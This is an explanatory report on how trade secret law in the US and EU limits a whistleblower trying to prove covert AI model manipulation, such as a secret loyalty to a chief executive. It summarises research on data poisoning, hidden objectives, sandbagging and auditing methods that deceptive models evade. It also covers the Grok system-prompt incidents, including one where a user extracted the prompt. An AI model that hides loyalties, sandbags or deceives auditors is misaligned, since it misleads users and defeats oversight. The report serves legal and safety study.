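# Trade secret law and the proof an AI whistleblower needs to show covert model manipulation

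## Why proof of a manipulated model is usually a trade secret

Covert model manipulation is a deliberate, undisclosed change to an AI model or its instructions that makes the model serve someone's hidden purpose. People outside the company see only the model's answers. Employees can see more, but they have a duty of confidentiality, and the company can claim that most of the files that would support an accusation are trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In the United States and the European Union, the owner can sue people who take or reveal such information. Both legal systems make exceptions for whistleblowers, but not for the same acts.

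### How a model gets its behaviour

If a programmer made an ordinary program favour the chief executive, a colleague could find the line of code responsible. Large AI models have no such line because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, they are networks that learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between the network's nodes. Each strength is a number called a "weight", and together the weights determine what the model does. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Anyone who opens one sees numbers, and researchers still have a poor understanding of how those numbers produce a given answer.

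In pre-training, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which gives it broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes its conduct. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people prefer and penalises those they do not. It uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers marked to show which one to reward. Suppose a user asks whether a chief executive handled a data leak well, and one answer sets out the criticism while the other plays it down. Rewarding the second answer shifts the model's weights slightly towards playing down criticism. Someone who wanted to make this a general habit would write several hundred such pairs on varied questions.

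A system prompt, the standing text instruction that an operator gives a model before it reads the user's message, changes the model's behaviour without any training. Small differences in the prompt can matter a good deal. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) gave eight leading models identical information about the merits of an investment and varied only two sentences of the system prompt, which named the model's superior as the chief executive, the board of directors or an external auditor. The models' choices shifted towards the chief executive's personal incentives, although the two sentences stated only a reporting line.

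### Hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty, which researchers mostly call a "secret loyalty", is a covert manipulation that makes a model favour a particular person or organisation without telling users. The beneficiary could be a hostile state, but *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also lists an executive at an AI company. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of that paper, sorts these loyalties by when they become active and how the model serves the beneficiary. A loyalty may become active only after a trigger such as a password, or the model may look for openings in every conversation. The model may produce one fixed output, or choose for itself whatever would serve the beneficiary best. The policy report *AI Integrity* (2026) puts a model that schemes for its beneficiary across many situations, with no trigger, at the sophisticated end of the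 range.

Under the summary's definition, someone must also have caused the loyalty on purpose, which is hard to prove. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but called it an unintended by-product of the model's information about who had made it. From outside, a deliberate bias can look the same as an unintended one. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which measured how far models play down controversies about their own makers, also allows that a model may reflect its maker's views intentionally or unintentionally. An employee who accuses an executive of ordering the bias therefore needs evidence of the order, which the company holds.

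### What counts as a trade secret

The US federal definition stands in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3), part of govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the official text. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) gave owners a federal civil claim that rests on it. The definition takes in all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, on two conditions:

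- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Information can be a trade secret regardless of how it is stored, or whether it is stored at all. An employee who recites a secret prompt from memory discloses the same secret as one who hands over the file.

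The EU defines a trade secret in Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the Trade Secrets Directive. According to *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026), this was the first definition common to all member states. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information counts as secret if people in the field do not generally know it "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". An AI company's dataset can therefore meet the secrecy test even if every item in it is public, provided that the selection is not.

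Most of what goes into a model can fit these definitions. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists model weights, training data, system prompts, research ideas and even knowledge of what does not work. Hattingh also notes that courts often decide whether information is a trade secret only when someone litigates it, and that until then companies have reason to treat every candidate as a secret. A whistleblower therefore has to decide what to do without a ruling on whether the evidence is a trade secret.

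Weights are the easiest case because they are expensive to produce and a rival could run them at once. Hattingh considers them very likely to be core trade secrets. Companies have had to argue harder over training data. In December 2025 xAI sued to stop a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets and their usage are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law during the case and faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law reported in *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The dispute had reached a federal appeals court by July 2026, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation,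 filed a brief, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

That setback does little to help an employee who holds actual training examples. AB 2013 concerns summaries, and a company has a stronger claim to more exact files. Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can claim secrecy more easily for specific "nuts and bolts" information than for general descriptions, because a competitor can copy specifics.

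The suit that came closest to testing trade secret protection for system prompts was between two medical AI companies. In February 2025 OpenEvidence accused its rival Pathway Medical of tricking its tool into revealing the full prompt. The complaint, as quoted by the legal publishing site JD Supra, describes a language model's instructions as an extremely valuable asset for any AI company. Pathway replied that typing questions into a public tool is lawful reverse engineering. No court decided the point in that case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the suit after another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway, and that it planned to press the same allegations against Doximity. Pathway's defence would do little for an employee, who reads the prompt inside the company and under a duty to keep it confidential.

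### Evidence of wrongdoing can still be a trade secret

Neither definition excludes information that reveals misconduct. Section 1833(b), in govinfo's text of the same title, is the DTSA immunity, which covers certain confidential disclosures of a trade secret made to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Congress would have had little reason to write it if evidence of a violation could never be a trade secret. The directive is structured similarly. Its whistleblower rule, Article 5(b), is an exception under which courts dismiss the owner's claim, and the definition in Article 2 has no matching exclusion.

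There is a decent argument that some of these documents are not trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable because people who could exploit it don't know it, and a message that would merely embarrass an executive is of no use to a rival. Recital 14 of the directive, which explains the definition, treats information as commercially valuable where disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests, which could include evidence of a scandal. But it also refers to a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality, and a company would struggle to claim one in concealing a fraud. Even where the argument succeeds, it may remove protection from only part of a file, since one message can contain both the order to bias a model and the technique for doing it.

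### Copying, disclosing and using

Misappropriation is the wrongful acquisition, disclosure or use of a trade secret. A leak may involve all three, and a person can be liable for one but not another.

Self-help copying, in which an employee takes company documents as evidence without a court order or the employer's consent, falls under acquisition. Under § 1839(5), acquiring a secret is misappropriation if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by "improper means", a term that covers theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. An engineer who opens a file because her job requires it has done nothing improper. If she then saves it to a private drive, the company will say that the copy breaches her duty of secrecy, and she will say that she already had the information lawfully. The US civil definition does not mention copying,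 so its text does not settle the dispute. Article 4(2)(a) of the European Union directive explicitly lists unauthorised copying of files, along with unauthorised access, as a form of unlawful acquisition.

An engineer who had lawful access to a trade secret and copied nothing can still misappropriate it by disclosing it to someone else. Section 1839(5)(B) covers a person who discloses, without consent, a secret that she learned under a duty to keep it. Article 4(3) of the directive likewise covers anyone who discloses a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement.

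Neither law gives a general definition of "use." Building a competing product with the secret is the obvious example, and running a copied checkpoint at home to test it for bias would arguably be another.

xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. Commenting on the first dismissal of the case, the litigator Sarah Tishler said that xAI had to show that OpenAI "actually received and used" the alleged secrets, and that hiring someone from a competitor was not enough. She is quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*. The judge dismissed the suit again in June 2026, this time without leave to amend, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

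The distinction matters for whistleblowers because the DTSA immunity covers "the disclosure of a trade secret" and does not mention acquisition. A court can order an employee to stop, award damages for the owner's loss and, if she acted wilfully and maliciously, award additional damages of up to twice that sum. Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and § 1832 covers unauthorised copying and downloading. But a prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, which would be hard to show against a person who copied a file only to report it.

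### Two protections that people confuse

An employee who reports a manipulation needs two protections, and she can have either without the other. She needs immunity in case the company sues her over its secrets or a prosecutor charges her. She also needs protection from retaliation in case the company fires her.

If someone brings a case against a whistleblower over the secret, she can use immunity as a defense, answering that the law does not hold her liable for that disclosure. In a retaliation case, she is the one who sues. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the American rules on retaliation as a patchwork. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, and the most important rule for employees of leading AI companies is California Labor Code § 1102.5, which forbids employers to punish workers for reporting violations of law to the government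 or inside the company. A protected disclosure is a report that such a law covers because of its subject, its recipient and the reporter's belief. An employee who wins a retaliation case may get compensation or her job back, but winning does not by itself defeat a trade secret claim over the files she took.

The DTSA immunity does not bar employers from firing anyone. It does let an employee who sues for retaliation give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she files any document containing it under seal and reveals it only under a court order. If she signed a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to reveal specified information, she could also be sued for breach of contract.

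Section 1102.5 and the part of the immunity that covers reports to officials both require an actual or suspected violation of law. A model that secretly flatters its maker's chief executive may deceive users without breaking any statute that the employee can name. LawAI considers the lack of protection for reporting dangers that break no law to be the most important gap in the California statute. SB 53, which was still a bill when LawAI wrote and is now California law, protects employees who report certain very large risks, but a bias towards one executive is not obviously one of them.

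### A fictional case

An engineer works on post-training at an AI company. She signed a nondisclosure agreement when she joined, and her job gives her authorised access to the model's training files and the messages about them. While checking a batch of preference data, she finds that an executive ordered 600 preference pairs that reward answers favouring the chief executive. The company has not told users. She is considering whether to take evidence, and she could take any of the following:

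- (a) the messages in which the executive approved the pairs
- (b) the model's system prompt, which is two pages long
- (c) the 600 pairs
- (d) the full dataset of two million examples, of which the 600 pairs make up 0.03 per cent
- (e) a checkpoint of the model, which fills two terabytes

She can open all five at work, but the company has not given her permission to copy any of them for herself. So far she has copied nothing and told nobody.

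## What experiments and public incidents show about the files needed as proof

The engineer in the fictional case would have to prove that the model favours the chief executive, that the 600 preference pairs made it do so, and that an executive wanted this result. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on finding a purpose deliberately trained into a model. In nearly all of them, the investigator only has to find the behaviour and doesn't have to prove who ordered it, because the researchers trained it into the model themselves.

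### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden purpose into a model and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model learned dozens of odd behaviors that all served this goal.

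*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated a model and three found its hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, attribute the difference to access. The teams that found the objective had the model's weights and training data, while the team that did not had only an API, which let it send the model questions and read its answers. This suggests that access matters, but only one team was restricted to the API, and it may have been less lucky. The experiment also doesn't show whether the successful teams needed the weights or the training data, since they had both.

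A later experiment on the same model partly addresses this. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity and therefore need the weights. The agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs. When Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the goal. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same test, so these rates may overstate its ability.

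Investigators who have a model but no record of its training can do very badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five models. Two "sandbagged", meaning that they hid their abilities during tests, and the other three did not but had strange habits that served as decoys. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and detectors that read the models' internal activity, and they classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three decoys. In a second phase, they could also train the models further, and they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the 2.5 that random guessing would average.

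An employee who took only a checkpoint would be in much the same position as the auditors, although hiding an ability is different from favouring a person, and the opposing team had built its models to fool them. She should probably worry more about accusing someone over a harmless quirk than about missing a manipulation.

Auditors do better when a model has not been trained to conceal its sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated agent worked together to audit five models. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic, none of which had such training, and cleared the two benign ones.

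### How much the weights add

AuditBench allows a more systematic comparison, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and are trained not to confess it. One of the behaviours is a hidden loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which did not need access to the weights, raised this to 58.0 per cent. With this tool, a second AI model writes many fragments of text for the target to continue, which requires more access than a normal chat window gives.

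Access to the weights helped only a little. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 44 per cent for the best earlier weight-based tool and 59 per cent for an investigator using its new method. The new rate is about one percentage point above that of the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested without weights. The method involves training several hundred copies of a model to have known behaviours, then training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each copy describe what it has learned. When attached to a suspect model from the same family, the adapter often makes that model describe itself too. Someone with a single stolen checkpoint would also need the original base model and a good deal of computing power to repeat the exercise.

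These rates also rest on a generous definition of success, because a run counts if any of the investigator's ten guesses is right. A whistleblower has to name one behaviour correctly. On the models hardest to audit, average success fell to 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapter on a replica of the model from the Marks game. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, against two without it. But the answers never mentioned optimising for the reward model's scores, which was the reason for all the others. If it is hard to find a purpose that is in the model from its weights, the weights are a poor place to look for the purpose of the person who trained it.

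Access to a model's internals seems to matter a lot when a company under investigation shows the auditor something other than the model's real answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers and a dishonest developer who sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. Access to the internals was decisive for catching the swap. The number of questions and the amount of computing power mattered more than access when the task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups on average. A constant bias towards a chief executive is arguably closer to the second task, and an outsider who can ask enough questions could measure it.

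Outsiders can't count on being offered more than that. Goyal and colleagues report that AI companies resist giving auditors access partly because of trade secrets. By their account, after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. The researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

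### Models trained to favour one person

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the engineer's problem. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of an open model to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user's views already leaned that way. In test conversations that met this condition, the models did so about 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

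Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models with five techniques that don't require access to the weights, and varied what the auditor knew beforehand. An auditor who knew only that models can have hidden loyalties found nothing, and knowing the condition that activated the loyalty did not help. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 17 per cent of 30 attempts on one model, and most of the other techniques did worse. An employee has an advantage because she often knows whom the model is meant to favour.

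Knowing the name brings a different risk, which is seeing loyalty that isn't there. When an automated auditor was given both the politician's name and the condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before it was trained to be loyal, so damning transcripts prove little by themselves. Lamerton and Roger got a clearer result when they repeated their questions with other politicians' names. One trained model showed the behaviour 18 per cent of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8 per cent for four others. The engineer could run the same comparison with the names of rival companies' chief executives, and so could a journalist with no access to company files.

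The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were. When one conversation in eight came from the tampered set, five of the seven with the top rating were tampered. When one in 32 did, one of the three with the top rating was tampered. These numbers are very small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might write data that passes such a check. But the monitor identified particular examples for a person to read, which none of the questioning techniques can do. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which sorts existing defences by what they require, notes that methods for picking out suspicious examples assume access to the training data.

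### A few hundred examples among millions

Tampering can work at a much smaller share than one conversation in 32. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 tampered documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Success depended on the number of tampered documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers tampered with post-training data.

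Producing gibberish on cue is a much simpler behaviour than favouring a person. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the loyalty took many times more examples than a fixed trigger did under the same training, so the number 250 can't be used to tell whether the engineer's 600 pairs were enough to bias her model. The finding that the tampered share of a dataset can be tiny still applies, and it affects how much of the dataset someone must see.

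Suppose that someone has tampered with 250 of 10 million documents, and an investigator reads a random sample of 10,000. Each document has a 0.0025 per cent chance of being a tampered one, so the sample contains 0.25 of them on average. The chance that it contains any at all is

1 − (1 − 0.000025)^10,000 ≈ 0.22,

or about 22 per cent. Nearly four times out of five, the investigator reads 10,000 clean documents from a dataset that isn't clean. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, the sample would have to contain about 120,000 documents, and the investigator would then have to recognise the three or so that matter.

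The fictional dataset is easier to search, with 600 tampered pairs in two million. A random sample of 10,000 contains three on average and has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. A sample of 100, the size that Lamerton and Roger gave their monitor, has about a 3 per cent chance.

An employee who copies only a small random sample may therefore get no evidence of the manipulation. A regulator who receives a clean sample from the company learns little from it. The engineer doesn't need to sample, since she knows which 600 pairs to look at, but the company can say she picked the worst 600 out of two million and that other pairs reward criticism of the chief executive. To answer that, someone has to search the full dataset for every pair about the chief executive and count how many reward criticism and how many penalize it. The count could settle the argument without anyone outside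 the company holding all two million pairs.

### The Grok prompts

Twice in 2025, the public learned of a changed system prompt without anyone taking files. In February, a user of the social network X asked Grok 3, xAI's chatbot, who spread the most disinformation there, and told it to print its instructions. According to eWeek, one instruction was to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, and that Musk was not involved (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

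On 14 May Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and it continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to block unreviewed changes, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It then posted the prompts there, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes.

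In February, the text that Grok printed became good evidence because xAI confirmed it. In May, Grok's replies to users again described its instructions, including an order to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* treats these replies as unreliable because language models can output false statements. It adds that xAI did not disclose how the model had been changed. If a company denies that an extracted prompt is genuine, someone has to produce the file. A published prompt helps show whether the extracted one is genuine only if it is the prompt the model runs on.

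The public did not learn who was behind the change in either incident. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out that xAI did not name the person responsible in May. xAI did say that the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, which suggests that it had a log, and such a log would normally record the account that made the edit. xAI may well have told the truth both times, but nobody outside the company could check whether an employee had acted alone or done what the boss asked.

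Both changes were also unusually easy to notice. In February a user could extract the plainly worded instruction, and in May Grok raised the same subject with everyone. The engineer's model learned its bias from preference pairs, so there is no written instruction to extract, and most people would not find it odd if an answer merely played down criticism of one executive.

### What each file can prove

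The table covers the engineer's five files and adds a change log, the record of who altered a prompt or dataset and when.

| File | Does the model behave this way? | What caused it? | Who intended it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | No: staff may have ignored the order | Only with a record that the company used the pairs | Yes, if the wording states the aim |
| Change log | No | Shows what changed and when | Shows whose account made the change, but not on whose orders |
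| System prompt | Only with a test of the model | Yes, if the behaviour stops when someone removes the instruction | Can state the aim, but seldom names its author |
| The 600 pairs | No | Show what the company meant to reward, if it used them | Suggest an aim, but not whose |
| Full dataset | No | Shows whether other pairs cancel out the 600 | Adds little |
| Checkpoint | Yes, when someone runs it | Only by comparison with an earlier checkpoint | No |

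Of her five files, only the messages are likely to connect the bias to a particular person's intention, but they can be ambiguous. An executive who writes "stop the model from attacking our CEO" may be ordering a hidden loyalty or correcting a model that really was unfair. If the pairs reward answers that leave out true and relevant criticism, the innocent explanation becomes hard to believe. A message about keeping the change from users would be even stronger evidence, because covert model manipulation has to be undisclosed as well as deliberate.

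She lacks proof that the 600 pairs were used to train the model that customers use. Companies prepare a lot of data that they never train on. A few lines from a training log showing that this batch was used to train this version of the model would supply that proof, and she might do well to look for them before considering two terabytes of weights. *AI Integrity* recommends that developers keep tamper-proof logs and auditable records of what data they used and where it came from. The recommendation is meant to protect against saboteurs, but the same records would show what data an executive had ordered into the training run. *AI Integrity* also warns that poisoned data leaves no obvious traces in the finished model, so the checkpoint is a poor substitute for such a log.

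Two checkpoints can provide more evidence than one. If the checkpoint saved before the company trained on the batch treats all chief executives alike and the one saved afterwards favours one of them, then something between the two saves caused the change. The cause could be the batch or anything else the model learned in that interval. To isolate the batch's effect, someone would have to repeat the training without the 600 pairs, and in practice only the company can do that.

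Careful questions put to the public model, with rival executives as a comparison, can usually show that the bias exists, and the checkpoint adds little. The checkpoint becomes important if the company quietly fixes the model after hearing of the complaint. xAI reversed the February instruction as soon as users objected, and after a change like that, nobody can repeat the test without the old checkpoint. The whistleblower need not be the one who keeps it.

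## The US immunity for confidential disclosure: the text and the rulings on it

The engineer in the fictional case can't prove much on her own, so she eventually has to show the messages or the preference pairs to someone outside the company. In the United States, the main federal protection for doing so is the DTSA immunity in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), which covers disclosure only to certain people and for certain purposes. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers the copying that usually precedes disclosure. Even a whistleblower with a sound defence may spend a long time in court before a judge accepts it.

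### How the immunity came about

Before 2016, an employee who gave an employer's secrets to the government had to rely on an exception that judges had developed case by case. The Berkeley law professor Peter Menell explained on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), while Congress was still considering the bill, that the exception depended on what the information was, why the person disclosed it and how she had acquired it. A company could sue an employee who had told only the government, and most potential whistleblowers had never heard of the exception.

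The federal criminal statute on trade secrets had its own exception for reports of suspected violations to a government body. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that it applied only if that body had lawful authority over the violation, so an employee who reported to the wrong agency was not covered.

In *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, Menell (2017) proposes a safe harbour with fixed rules for whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets to a "trusted intermediary", such as a government official or a lawyer. Officials have legal duties to protect trade secrets and lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, so a whistleblower who tells only them can start an investigation without any competitor learning the secret. An early draft of the article reached congressional staff, and Menell writes that section 7 of the DTSA, which became § 1833(b), implements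 his proposals.

Senators Charles Grassley and Patrick Leahy sponsored the amendment, and the Senate passed the Act 87 to 0 on 4 April 2016. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Volume 162, Number 50* (2016), Grassley said the amendment would help people "best in a position to report illegal conduct" to come forward. An active opponent of the Act also welcomed the amendment, calling it "narrow, but potentially useful" in Freedom to Tinker's *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers* (2016).

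### What the text requires

The immunity protects "an individual", which on its face excludes companies and non-profit organisations. The individual need not be an employee of the company that owns the secret. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), in the federal district court for northern Ohio, an employee of a consulting firm that FirstEnergy had hired successfully claimed the immunity.

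Someone who meets the conditions has no criminal or civil liability for the disclosure under any federal or state trade secret law. Without the words "or State", the provision would give little protection, because a company that lost its federal claim could still sue under state law in most of the country. When the bill was pending, 47 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016).

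The disclosure has to be made "in confidence" to an attorney or to a federal, state or local government official. It can reach the official "directly or indirectly", so the engineer could give the messages to her lawyer and have the lawyer pass them on. The official's agency no longer needs authority over the violation. Congress did not define "in confidence". In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), an employee used company information in complaints to a California state agency, and the judge could not tell from the early court papers whether she had made them in confidence. Sending a file marked confidential to a named investigator should qualify, while posting a comment on a regulator's public website presumably would not.

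She must also disclose the secret "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A strict reading of "solely" would exclude anyone with a grudge or a hope of reward, and many whistleblowers have one or the other. Other federal laws reward whistleblowers. The False Claims Act, for example, gives a person who exposes fraud against the government a share of what the government recovers. In FirstEnergy, the companies argued that the man's motives might be mixed. Judge Philip Calabrese replied that motives which "may not be entirely pure" made no difference when nobody alleged that the man had disclosed the files more widely than the statute allows. The judge's reading seems better because the test then depends on what the person did with the secret, which a court can check.

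The immunity may not cover what a whistleblower later does with the material. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), as the Ohio court describes it, a Utah judge held that the immunity protected giving material about suspected health care fraud to a lawyer and the Justice Department, but not the alleged use of the same material to solicit patients and encourage malpractice claims.

Separately, a person can disclose a trade secret in a complaint or other document filed in a lawsuit "or other proceeding", provided that she files it under seal, which keeps it off the public record. This part of the text does not include the word "solely". If she sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation, she can also use the secret in that case, subject to the conditions on sealing and court orders described earlier.

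Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy document that sets out how to report suspected violations. This applies to contracts signed or updated after 11 May 2016. An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but it cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees under the DTSA. Suppose a disclosure cost the company $1 million and the court finds that the employee acted wilfully and maliciously. She could owe up to $3 million plus the company's legal fees if the employer gave notice, but only $1 million if it didn't. In *Xoran Holdings v. Luick* (2017), a Michigan court refused exemplary damages and legal fees because the employer had not given notice, according to IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*.

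### Recipients outside the immunity

The list does not include journalists or the public. If the engineer sends the executive's messages to a newspaper, § 1833(b) gives her no immunity, however serious the wrongdoing and however careful the reporter. Other law is unlikely to protect her either. In *UL v. Callington* (August 2025), a company sued a whistleblower for breaking the confidentiality terms of his employment agreements. According to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025), the federal court in northern Illinois held that giving confidential corporate information to the media is not protected reporting under federal or state law.

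The newspaper could lawfully publish the messages even if the engineer who supplied them had to pay damages. In a footnote to its report, the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that courts should apply the Act consistently with *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). In that case the Supreme Court protected members of the press who disclosed information that someone else had obtained illegally, particularly on a matter of public concern.

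The statute's omission of outside evaluators, private groups that test AI models for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, may matter more for covert model manipulation than for ordinary fraud. A lawyer can usually understand a false invoice, but few lawyers can tell what 600 preference pairs would do to a model, so the lawyer will want an expert. The statute protects disclosure to an attorney and indirect disclosure to an official, but it does not specify whether the lawyer may show the file to a technical expert first. Arguably, hiring an expert under a duty of confidentiality is part of "investigating". The safer course is to let the government's technical staff do the analysis, because they are officials.

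Foreign regulators are probably also excluded, since the text names only federal, state and local officials. Sending files abroad could also expose an employee to a harsher charge, economic espionage under Section 1831, which carries up to 15 years in prison for taking or sending a trade secret while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government. A prosecutor would struggle to describe a complaint to a consumer regulator that way, but an employee who can choose between governments would be safer reporting to an American one.

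### A suspected violation of law

The engineer has to suspect that someone broke the law, but she doesn't have to be right. The text doesn't say the suspicion must be reasonable, although a judge might interpret it to require that. It also covers "investigating" a suspected violation, so if she doesn't know whether secretly biasing a model is illegal, she can take the question and the evidence to a lawyer.

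The suspected violation also does not have to be a major one. *Christian v. Lannett* (2018) began as a former employee's suit over sex and disability discrimination. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* notes that the court readily treated discrimination as a suspected violation, although the employee was not exposing fraud to any agency.

But the immunity requires a suspected violation of law. Suppose the lawyer reads the messages and concludes that a model which plays down criticism of its maker's chief executive breaks no statute. The engineer's disclosure to the lawyer was still protected. Giving the file to an official is much harder to defend, because she would be reporting conduct that she has been told is lawful. If she does so because she thinks people ought to know, her purpose is decent, but § 1833(b) does not mention it.

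Whether a model's hidden loyalty breaks the law would depend largely on what the company had told people. If it advertised the model as impartial, the advertisement is false, and consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims about products. A false statement to investors could break securities law. The hardest case is a company that said nothing about impartiality and secretly trained the model to favour its boss. None of the rulings below involves an AI model, so there is no guidance on how a judge would treat such a case.

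A lawyer who can name the suspected violation early improves the whistleblower's odds. The man in the FirstEnergy case downloaded files on financial controls after prosecutors had indicted the speaker of the Ohio House in a scandal that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, so it was obvious what he suspected. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), the employee's lawyer wrote more vaguely that the documents "may be evidence" on matters under government inquiry, and the judge found that insufficient.

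### Does the immunity cover copying?

The immunity provision mentions disclosure but not acquisition. Paragraph (b)(5) adds that, unless the subsection expressly provides otherwise, it should not be read to authorise or excuse an act that other law prohibits, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". The Senate Judiciary Committee also stressed that the provision "immunizes the act of disclosure". On this narrow reading, an engineer who downloads the 600 pairs and then sends them to her lawyer is immune only for sending them.

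Lawyers who advise employers rely on the distinction between acquiring a trade secret and disclosing it. The law firm Pepper Hamilton (2019) asked its clients to consider whether the immunity covers acquisition as well as disclosure. IPWatchdog tells companies to find out at once whether a whistleblower had authority to acquire the information, because in its view the immunity does not cover unlawful acquisition. It also advises companies never to concede that the immunity applies.

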